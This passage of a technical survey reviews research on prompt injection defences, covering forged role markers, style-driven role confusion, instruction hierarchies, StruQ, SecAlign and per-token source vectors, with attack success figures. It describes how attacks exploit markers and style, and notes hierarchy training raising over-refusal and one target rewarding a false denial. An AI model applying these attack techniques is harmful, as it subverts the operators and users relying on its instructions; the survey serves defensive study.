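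A more complete fix is to tokenize trusted and outside text separately, and to remove the step that recognises special strings from the tokenizer used for outside text. This requires no training, but the application has to track which parts of the prompt came from outside. The fix didn't change the tokens in any of the 545 ordinary tool outputs checked. Task completion was 69.0% with the fix and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise. But against an attacker who adapts to it, the fix lowered the best success rate for direct harm by only 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points.

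### Role probes

The evidence so far concerns the effect of adding a forged marker. To study how well genuine markers work, Ye and colleagues measured which role a model internally assigns to each token.

They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A probe trained on real conversations would be ambiguous, because text between user markers also sounds like a user, and the probe could learn either cue. Ye and colleagues therefore took neutral passages from web and pretraining data and placed each passage between the markers of every role in turn. The words were identical in all versions, so only the effect of the markers could tell them apart. For roles $r$ and a token's internal vector $h$ at some layer, the probe computes

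$$p(r\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h+b_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{w_{r'}\cdot h+b_{r'}}},$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constants $b_r$. The team used 250 passages per model, which made about 1,250 training texts once each passage had appeared in every role, and left out the vectors of the markers themselves. Because some templates place the answer after a block of reasoning, they also added random filler so that the position of a passage wouldn't give its role away.

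They then ran the probe on a short conversation in which gpt-oss-20b answered a user about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning got a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. The probe had not been trained on conversations, so these scores suggest that it measures something real. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation between user markers, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The way the reasoning was written had the same effect on the model's internal state as the reasoning markers, and the user markers did not prevent this.

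Because one conversation is weak evidence, the team repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models. They put text written by real users between tool markers, where a model should treat it as outside material.

| Model | User score between user markers | User score between tool markers | Tool score between tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
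| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool markers have some effect, since the same text scored at most 5.3% as tool output when placed between user markers. But the style of the text has a larger effect in all four models.

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. Attacks that exploit it succeeded about 60% of the time against six models that resist standard attacks almost completely. The probe's user score for an injected command also predicted whether more conventional prompt injections would succeed. In 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b working as an agent, 2% succeeded in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. In a regression that controlled for the role each injection claimed, the user score had a coefficient of 6.01, so raising the score from 0.25 to 0.75 would multiply the odds of success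 by $e^{6.01\times0.5}$, or about 20.

This result does not establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. The probe finds a direction along which markers and style have similar effects, but the model could also store the marker in another direction that this probe doesn't read. Researchers could look for such a direction by training a probe on passages whose style conflicts with their markers. If it exists, the models evidently make too little use of it, and better training might change that.

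### Reconciling markers with style

The two sets of results seem to conflict because they measure different effects. Zhan and colleagues found that reserved markers raised attack success by up to 66 points. They compared prompts with identical text, so this gap measures what the marker adds to a given text. Ye and colleagues put the same passages under different markers and found that style overrode the markers, with the passages keeping most of the role their style suggested.

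Both effects can be large in the same model. As an illustration, suppose that a model treats a passage as a user's instruction with log-odds of $-4+3m+4s$, where $m$ is 1 if a user marker comes before the passage and $s$ is 1 if the passage sounds like a user. The probabilities are then:

| | Doesn't sound like a user | Sounds like a user |
|---|---|---|
| No user marker | 2% | 50% |
| User marker | 27% | 95% |

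Adding the marker to a passage that sounds like a user produces a rise of 45 points, and changing only the style of a passage without the marker produces a rise of 48. The formula also shows why a marker can appear useless. If the style counted for 8 instead of 4, the values in the second column would be 98% and 99.9%, and the marker would add about 2 points.

Models probably differ in how much weight they give each cue. Qwen3 is the only family both teams tested, though in different versions, and both found that text has more influence there. Zhan and colleagues found strong effects of the reserved token on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, none of which Ye and colleagues tested. Running both tests on the same models would show whether those families depend more on markers.

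The genuine tool markers fail in both sets of experiments, but for different reasons. In one set, a forged marker is encoded as a reserved token and comes after the genuine one, so even a model that interpreted markers perfectly would follow it. The tokenizer can prevent this kind of forgery. In the other set, the text only sounds like another role and contains no forged marker for the tokenizer to remove.

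### Shortcuts that models learn

A model can come to rely on style because the cues for a role nearly always agree in its training data. The system prompt has system markers, comes first and contains a task, so training does little to make the model favor the markers over the other two cues. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines which cues models pick up when developers fine-tune them to tell roles apart.

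They first tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on data modelled on OpenAI's training for ranking roles. The system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, and an extra sentence cancelled this restriction. That sentence should carry more weight in the system prompt than in the user's message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system prompt and 99.8% when it was in the user's message, compared with 74% and 100% for the original model. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to roles, probably because it had learned to refuse whenever a sentence of this kind appeared.

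For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of the training data so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising them. Each system prompt contained a task, such as classifying or translating a text, and the user's message could be read either as material for the task or as a request. In one example, the task is to say whether a question expects a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, so the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" is "Hypothetical". They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 such examples and tested it on attacks against a system prompt meant to protect a password.

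The model resisted 90% and 86% of the attacks in two test sets, up from 10% and 0%. But it failed on some easy cases, where the user's message asked for the kind of task that had appeared in training system prompts. When the team swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the replies hardly changed. The model had learned to carry out certain types of task wherever they appeared. Adding training examples with the contents swapped mostly fixed this. On the two harder test sets, the model resisted 96% and 72% of attacks, up from 33%.

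The improved model had a different weakness. When a few harmless general sentences came before the main instruction in the system prompt, its accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy fell much less when the same sentences came after the instruction. To test whether distance from the start was the cause, Wang and colleagues inserted tokens without content and, separately, changed only the position numbers that the model received. Both changes also lowered accuracy. The model treated the first tokens as instructions and everything after them roughly alike, whether it came from the system or the user.

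Ye and colleagues later found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, which they had not fine-tuned. They removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100. Unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. The probe can't have learned this from its own training data, where every role occurred at the same positions.

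Wang and colleagues suggest that models already single out the first tokens of a sequence during pretraining, when the data contains few role markers. They reduced the problem by adding examples with text before the main instruction, but they expect a model repaired this way to learn another shortcut.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues' own remedy strengthens the signal that distinguishes the roles. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally has position $k+1$. They gave it position $k+1+d$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512, numbered the rest of the user's message from there, and fine-tuned the model with these position numbers.

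Llama 3 and Gemma 2 encode position so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. The gap adds $d$ to the distance between any token in the system prompt and any token in the user's message, but leaves distances within each unchanged. Every user token therefore carries evidence of its role, even if the model ignores the markers. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original 2,300 examples. For the middle column, the team also trained the role markers' embeddings.

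| Model and test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Marker embeddings trained too | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, TensorTrust Extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, TensorTrust Hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

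On the other two sets, Gemma resisted nearly every attack under all three methods. The gap helped most against attempts to extract the system prompt, but on one set it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also reduced the damage from text placed before the main instruction. On ordinary password checks, the Llama model's accuracy was 96 to 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

Training the marker embeddings barely helped. This is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' finding that a marker's vector can have great authority, because a strong signal at the start of a turn doesn't ensure that the model still represents whose turn it is hundreds of tokens later. The position gap supplies that information at every token. The application sets the gap, so an attacker can't change it by choosing different words.

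These results come from models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and a setting with two roles, where the user's message never contains a valid instruction. An assistant that reads email needs at least a third role for tool output, which can be long. With a gap of 512, a token 700 positions before the reply is in the system prompt if the user's message is short, but may be in the user's message if that message is long.

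## Training models to rank instructions by role

A model that identifies every speaker correctly still needs a rule for which one to follow when their instructions conflict. An instruction hierarchy ranks the roles so that the model follows the instruction from the higher one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns only whether a model carries out a given instruction. The difference complicates both training and testing, because a model that breaks a system rule may have misjudged the ranking or may just be bad at following that kind of rule.

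### The first proposal

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training models to rank instructions by role. It compares an application built on a language model to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, so instructions in a web page can carry as much authority as those from the company behind the application. The paper ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool outputs. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

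Most user requests are legitimate, so a model should not obey only the top role. Wallace and colleagues therefore divide lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. If the system message sets up a bot that sells cars, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A demand to buy a car for one dollar is misaligned. A question about the Navier–Stokes equation is also misaligned because it is unrelated to cars, even though it doesn't contradict the system message. The model should ignore misaligned instructions when it can, and refuse when it can't otherwise proceed.

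The training examples come from two methods. For aligned instructions, a language model writes a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The team distributes the pieces over different roles and trains the model to give the answer to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, the target is the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them. With $h$ for the higher-ranked text and $\ell$ for the lower-ranked instruction, supervised training on either kind minimises

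$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid h,\ell),$$

and only the source of the target $y$ differs. It answers $h$ and $\ell$ together in the aligned case, and $h$ alone in the misaligned case.

Wallace and colleagues created separate training data for some situations. When the task is to translate or summarise a text, they treat every instruction inside the text as misaligned. They produced the targets with a model that had an extra system message telling it to treat the text as data, discarded the cases where the injection worked anyway, and trained the final model without the extra message. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that plants instructions in search results. They also trained the final model to refuse requests to reveal the system message but still answer harmless questions, such as whether the assistant has a browser. In one target, the model says that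 no earlier message exists, so this training also rewards a false statement.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a model trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack the team had excluded from the training data: jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser. The two models had comparable general capability scores. Training worked far better than explaining the ranking in a system message.

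The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On two of the four sets of harmless requests, it complied nearly as often as the comparison model. The gap was larger on the other two, which contained questions about the system message and requests that resemble jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues' version of GPT-3.5, which refused regardless of role after similar fine-tuning, gives some reason for doubt.

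### Priority and authority

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into a procedure. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies. The procedure goes through the roles from the top, and the instructions of the $i$-th role allow a set of replies $\mathcal{C}_i$:

$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

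Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, the developer wants the word "kiwi" in every reply, and the user asks for plain prose. No reply can be both JSON and plain prose, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for French instead, the model should reply with JSON in French that includes the word "kiwi". Taken literally, the formula discards all of a role's instructions if any one of them conflicts with a higher-ranked role's, so it makes more sense to apply it to each instruction separately.

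The formula has a bigger gap in the case of the supplier's email. An assistant could both write the summary and send the contact list, so the two sets overlap, and under the formula it should send the list unless a higher role has forbidden it. Wallace and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that every instruction in a tool's output is misaligned. To stop prompt injection, a ranking therefore needs a second rule about which sources may give instructions at all.

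OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes both rules under the name "chain of command". *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the order of authority in the first version, from 2024, as platform, developer, user and tool. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order in the next version as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Within a rank, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later instructions override earlier ones. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) lists the levels as root, system, developer and user, and notes that tool outputs have no authority by default. Under that rule, the model treats the instruction in the email as information about the email, whether or not it conflicts with another instruction.

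OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's own policies are also ranked. Developers and users can't override a small set of hard rules at the root or system level, so the model should refuse to help make a bomb. Most other policies are defaults that instructions can override. For example, a user who asks the model to roast them should generally get a roast, despite the policy against abuse. The model can adjust its tone to the context, but it should depart from objectivity only if a user explicitly asks.

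The Spec deliberately omits internal token formats because OpenAI may change them while the intended behaviour stays the same. A rank in the Spec therefore affects the model only if the chat template represents it and post-training teaches the model to act on it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision also updates the chain of command and makes controlling side effects a user-level principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. But the emphasis on intent makes compliance harder to test, because a program can check whether a reply is valid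 JSON but not whether it does what the developer meant.

Current models don't fully follow the new text, OpenAI says in CNA's report *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company's March post gives several reasons. Training lags behind revisions of the Spec and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as happened with the shortcuts for telling roles apart.

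Anthropic's rules for Claude include a related ranking of the parties Claude works for. *When Context Gets Root* describes this ranking as explicitly non-strict, so a higher rank doesn't settle every conflict.

### StruQ: a prompt and its data

The simplest hierarchy has two levels, only one of which can give instructions. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, built such a system for applications that apply a fixed prompt to outside data. The task is easier for the model than in Wallace and colleagues' scheme because it never has to decide whether an instruction in the data is legitimate.

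A program called the front-end assembles the input. It separates the prompt, data and reply with reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that spells one of them. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one string can join the text on either side to spell another. Chen and colleagues initialized each reserved token's embedding with a copy of the embedding of the ordinary word it replaces, after finding that fine-tuning couldn't teach the model a new token's embedding from scratch.

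The model then learns to follow only the prompt. Each training example has a prompt, some data and a correct reply. Half of the examples stay as they are. A quarter get the instruction from another example at the end of their data, and the last quarter get a more elaborate injection that imitates the format of a conversation. Examples without data also stay unchanged. The target is always the correct reply to the real prompt, so the loss is

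$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the input with any injection and $y_w$ the wanted reply. Every injected instruction is an ordinary task from the same dataset, so nobody has to write attacks for training.

Chen and colleagues applied this to two base models with 7 billion parameters. The first row of the table shows the most successful hand-written attack in each column.

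| Measure | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attacks | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attacks written by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attacks optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Win rate on ordinary requests | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

The team also attacked its own filter with delimiters that nearly match the real ones. These almost always worked on the undefended models but succeeded at most 1% of the time against StruQ. The optimised attacks succeeded more often. Chen and colleagues point out that optimisation fits each injection to the task, and that 68% of the injections the other model wrote were close in meaning to the real prompt. The injections in training came from random examples and were unrelated to the prompt.

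### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer as well

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute StruQ's weakness to its loss, which includes the desired reply but not the undesired one. In an image classifier with ten classes, raising the probability of the right class lowers the probabilities of the others. But a language model with $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible replies of length $L$, so making one more probable does little to lower the probability of any other particular reply, such as the reply to the injected instruction.

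SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For an injected input $x$, let $y_w$ be the reply to the real prompt and $y_l$ the reply to the injection. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on human preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

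Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta=0.1$. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doesn't change the probability of $y_w$ and lowers the log probability of $y_l$ by 20, the bracket becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

Building the pairs requires no human raters, because the injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset and that example's correct answer serves as the unwanted reply, $y_l$. In an experiment on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the unwanted reply to about −140 and SecAlign lowered it to about −300, without making the wanted reply less probable.

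Chen and colleagues then tried three methods of optimised attack on two instruction-tuned models. These are the success rates of the best one in each case:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

StruQ lowered the Llama model's win rate on ordinary requests by about 4.5 points, and SecAlign didn't lower it. On three base models, optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

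StruQ has never withstood optimised attacks, though they succeeded less often on the newer models here than in the original tests. The evidence for SecAlign is harder to judge. The attacker in these tests had the finished model's weights and knew its template, which is more than most real attackers have. But the developers of the defence ran the tests, and two of the three optimisers were adapted from jailbreaking methods. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), cited by Guo and colleagues, reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. The 1% and 8% figures are therefore best read as results against these three optimisers only.

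The team later used an improved version to build an open model with 70 billion parameters, which it describes as more robust than existing industry solutions. One hand-written attack succeeded 1% of the time against GPT-4o mini, which reportedly uses OpenAI's hierarchy, and 0% of the time against the SecAlign models. This is weak evidence about which method works better, because the underlying models are entirely different and the researchers couldn't run optimised attacks through OpenAI's interface.

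### Conflicts that a program can check

An instruction hierarchy should work when two honest people want different things, not only when a model faces hostile text. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together: English or French, capitals or lower case, at least 300 words or fewer than 50, at least ten sentences or fewer than five, certain keywords or none of them, and one word at least five times or fewer than two. A program can check whether a reply follows each instruction, so no judge is needed. Each pair is applied to 100 everyday writing tasks, with each instruction taking a turn as the system's, which gives 1,200 test cases.

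In the basic version, the system message contains one instruction, and the user's message contains the task and the opposite instruction. A second version repeats the task in the system message, and a third adds a statement to the system message that the model must always follow its instruction. The team ran all three with short prompts and with long, realistic ones. The table shows how often replies followed the system message's instruction. All columns but the last use short prompts.

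| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis | Average of all conflict versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The "no conflict" column shows that the models could follow the instructions when they didn't conflict. In the conflict cases, some replies satisfied neither instruction, so Geng and colleagues also computed the fraction that followed the system among replies that satisfied exactly one. This fraction is $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$, where $R_1$ is the share of all replies that satisfy only the system's instruction and $R_2$ is the share that satisfy only the user's. It was 14.4% for Qwen, 23.6% for Claude and 47.5%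 for GPT-4o mini.

An instruction's content often mattered more than its source. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and avoiding the keywords to using them. They mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of replies. When the two GPT models mentioned it, they almost never then followed the user's instruction, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training.

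The researchers then put both instructions into a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the share of clear decisions that followed the source with more standing, next to the share that followed the system message in the earlier test.

| Model | System over user | CEO | *Nature* paper | Majority of experts |
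|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Pretraining text is full of people deferring to bosses, experts and majorities, while system and user roles appear mainly in post-training. This explanation agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that base models give no special weight to reserved role markers, though neither team tested it.

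The comparison is weaker than it looks. Each attribution appeared with both instructions and in both orders, so an attribution with no effect would score 50%. By that measure, the expert majority clearly influenced all three models. The CEO and the journal influenced GPT-4o mini but barely affected Qwen, and Claude followed the intern and the blog more than half the time. The role test wasn't balanced in the same way. The system's instruction always came first, and in the basic version the user's instruction was next to the task, so position may explain some of the low scores for roles. However, the researchers found that order made little difference in the test of social standing.

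All six models are also old now. GPT-5-Mini scored 92% on System IFEval, another test of conflicts between system and user instructions, before OpenAI gave it special training.

### IH-Challenge

A developer can try to teach a ranking with reinforcement learning by generating conflicting instructions, letting the model reply, and rewarding it for following the right one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies three problems with this approach. A model can fail because the instructions are difficult and be penalized as if it had misjudged the roles. If another model judges the replies, its mistakes become part of the reward. A model can also earn a high reward through a useless shortcut, most often by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

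The IH-Challenge dataset addresses these problems through its task design. Each task has a simple instruction in a higher role, an empty slot for a message in a lower role, and a short Python program that grades the reply. In one example, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. A good reply defines the word without using it, while a refusal doesn't help the user. The program checks only whether the reply follows the higher-role instruction, so it stays valid whatever text fills the slot. To discourage refusals, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that an attacking model has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. The other groups have a single constraint, two to six constraints, or a strict format for information that the model must find in a message.

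During training, a second language model without safety training fills the slot. It proposes a message, receives the current trained model's response and the program's grade, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The trained model then produces several replies to the final version and learns from their grades. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder because it revises them against a model that keeps improving.

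Guo and colleagues used this to train GPT-5-Mini into an internal model called GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the individual scores, where higher is better:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Conversations, system against user | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations, developer against user | 83% | 95% |
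| Conversations, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Chat win rate against o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

The gains extended well beyond the training tasks. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7% without a loss of helpfulness, although no training task involved safety policies and a program could not have graded such a task. The model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, which is surprising if it learned a general ranking. Chat quality fell by five or six points on measures meant to reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues call these losses slight, but they would probably matter to a company that sells ChatGPT.

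Without the tasks against over-refusal, training pushed the model strongly towards refusing. Its score for handling permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A team that measured only attacks would have chosen this worse model, because its robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%.

The 100% on prompt injections was measured on a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. Those who beat a given task on a given system shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, despite averaging more attempts per task on GPT-5-Mini-R (52 versus 33). When a second copy of the model checked every reply for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. The team also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking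 model against a frozen GPT-5-Mini-R. Its success rate started low and kept rising, though more slowly when the second copy checked replies.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds preference pairs like SecAlign's. It combines two instructions for processing a text and runs a Python program for each to produce the wanted and unwanted replies. The programs guarantee that each reply correctly follows its instruction.

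### More than four ranks

An agent that works for a company may receive instructions from the platform, the company, a department's settings, the user, other agents and a dozen tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. With $k$ levels, a model must rank $k(k-1)/2$ pairs correctly, or 10 pairs for five levels and 66 for twelve. Covering every pair with training examples soon becomes impractical, so a model with many levels has to learn a general way to compare ranks.

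*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests for that ability. It replaces fixed roles with a number on each instruction in the prompt, which also states that the lower number wins. Another version uses a continuous scale, so an application can always insert a new rank between two existing ones. High-ranked instructions can appear anywhere, so a model can't simply trust whatever comes first. However, the numbers are in-text tags, so an application would need to keep such tags out of outside text, as StruQ's filter does for delimiters.

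The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, and about half of the tasks involve programming. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of ten leading models at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%. Both scores are far below the more than 99% reported for conventional two-level tests.

Part of the drop may be arithmetic. If a task contained ten independent conflicts and counted as solved only when the model resolved all ten, a model that resolved each one 92% of the time would solve $0.92^{10}$, or about 43%, of the tasks. That would still be a poor result for an agent that has to respect every limit on what it may do. The two kinds of test also require different skills. A model can do well with two familiar roles by learning how system and user messages usually relate, but when the prompt assigns numbers, the model has to read and compare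 them each time.

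## Adding a source vector to every token

A model can rank instructions by source only if it knows the source of each one. Chat templates and numbered ranks put that information in a few tokens of the text, and the model has to work out which other tokens it applies to. An additive metadata channel attaches the information to every token. The application supplies a source label $s_i$ for the token $x_i$ at each position $i$, and the model's first layer receives

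$$h_i=E(x_i)+r(s_i),$$

where $E$ is the embedding table and $r$ is a much smaller table with one vector per source. "Send" in the user's request and "send" in the supplier's email then enter the model as different vectors.

The original transformer added position vectors in the same way. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, added a segment vector to each token to show which of two passages it belonged to. The segment vectors were for a training task in which the model judged whether one sentence followed another. Wu and colleagues adapted them in their Instructional Segment Embedding. They also gave the model's own output a label, partly because a reply can contain instructions, such as a request for more details.

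### What attention can do with the label

With source vectors, the first-layer attention score splits into the four terms given at the start. Here $e_i$ is short for $E(x_i)$, $r_i$ for $r(s_i)$, and $W$ again combines the query and key matrices. Each term lets the model learn something different:

| Term | Depends on | Example of what the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| $e_iWe_j^{\top}$ | Both words | A pronoun attends to a name |
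| $e_iWr_j^{\top}$ | The word at $i$, the source of $j$ | "Wrote" in a reply attends to text from an email |
| $r_iWe_j^{\top}$ | The source of $i$, the word at $j$ | Reply tokens attend to verbs |
| $r_iWr_j^{\top}$ | Both sources | Reply tokens give email text less weight |

With four sources, the last term is a set of 16 constants for each attention head. A constant of −3 multiplies each email token's weight by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, relative to a user token with an otherwise equal score.

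Because the source vector is added to each token's vector, attention in the first layer can't make a word's effect depend on its source. It can give the instructions in an email less weight only by giving the whole email less weight. An assistant that summarises email needs to treat instructions differently from other content, since it should use a new meeting day but ignore a request for the contact list. The model can learn to make this distinction only in later computations, after the network that follows attention has combined each token's content with its source.

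### Long prompts

The main argument for labelling every token is that it keeps the signal from fading in long prompts. In the earlier calculation, a control token's share of the attention fell from about 60% to 1.5% as the prompt grew, and Wu and colleagues likewise expect the signal from a few role markers to fade in long tasks such as summarising a novel. An added vector doesn't have to compete for attention, because the ten-thousandth token of an email carries the same source vector as the first.

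The calculation overstates the problem with markers, though. An early layer can copy a marker's information onto each token that follows it, and later layers can then read the role at the token itself. Zverev and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts in which the words alone didn't reveal the difference. The classifiers became reliable only after several layers in a conventional model with markers, but were perfect from the start in a model with source information in the embeddings.

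Markers can also give every token a role, but the model has to infer that role and can get it wrong. Ye and colleagues found that text written in a user's style kept most of its user role even between tool markers. The application sets the added vector, so the style of the text can't change it.

A label on every token still doesn't limit the total influence of a long document. Suppose a reply token attends to 100 instruction tokens with a score of 0 and $n$ email tokens with a score of −3. The email's share of the attention is

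$$\frac{n\,e^{-3}}{100+n\,e^{-3}},$$

which is about 5% for an email of 100 tokens and 83% for one of 10,000.

### Separating the vector from the fine-tuning

A pretrained model needs fine-tuning to use source vectors, but fine-tuning on examples with injected instructions can make a model more robust to them even without source vectors, as with StruQ and SecAlign. To measure what the vectors contribute, researchers have to compare models trained on the same data with and without them.

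Wu and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B and about 50,000 instruction examples. One version of the data was clean. In the other, half of the examples that included data also contained an injected instruction, which the model learned to ignore. The team marked the parts of the prompt with either ordinary text or reserved tokens, and trained each version with and without source vectors. Expressed as attack success rates, the averages over 17 fixed attacks were:

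| Marking of the prompt | Clean training data | Training data with injections |
|---|---|---|
| Text labels | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| Text labels and source vectors | 75.5% | 5.4% |
| Reserved tokens | 75.2% | 0.3% |
| Reserved tokens and source vectors | 49.0% | 0.2% |

When models were trained on clean data, neither reserved tokens nor source vectors helped alone, but together they cut the success rate by about a third. Wu and colleagues recommend using both. It is unclear from the results why the two depend on each other. Clean data contains no injected instructions, so training may do little to make the model use the vectors, but that would be equally true when reserved tokens are added.

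When the training data included injections, fine-tuning with reserved tokens alone cut the attack success rate to 0.3%, which left almost no room for the vectors to improve it. The vectors helped more against attacks that differed from the training examples. When the injected text appeared at both the beginning and the end of the data, the average success rate over four attacks was 17.1% with reserved tokens alone and 9.7% with vectors added.

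A second set of experiments used Llama-3-8B, whose chat template already has reserved role markers, and data modelled on OpenAI's training for its instruction hierarchy. Source vectors raised resistance to prompt injection by 5 to 25 points. The gain was largest for the model trained mostly on ordinary chats, without examples of conflicting instructions. The vectors also improved answers to ordinary requests in some cases. For the model trained on conflicting instructions, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose from 79.3% to 83.4%, but the model complied with slightly fewer harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

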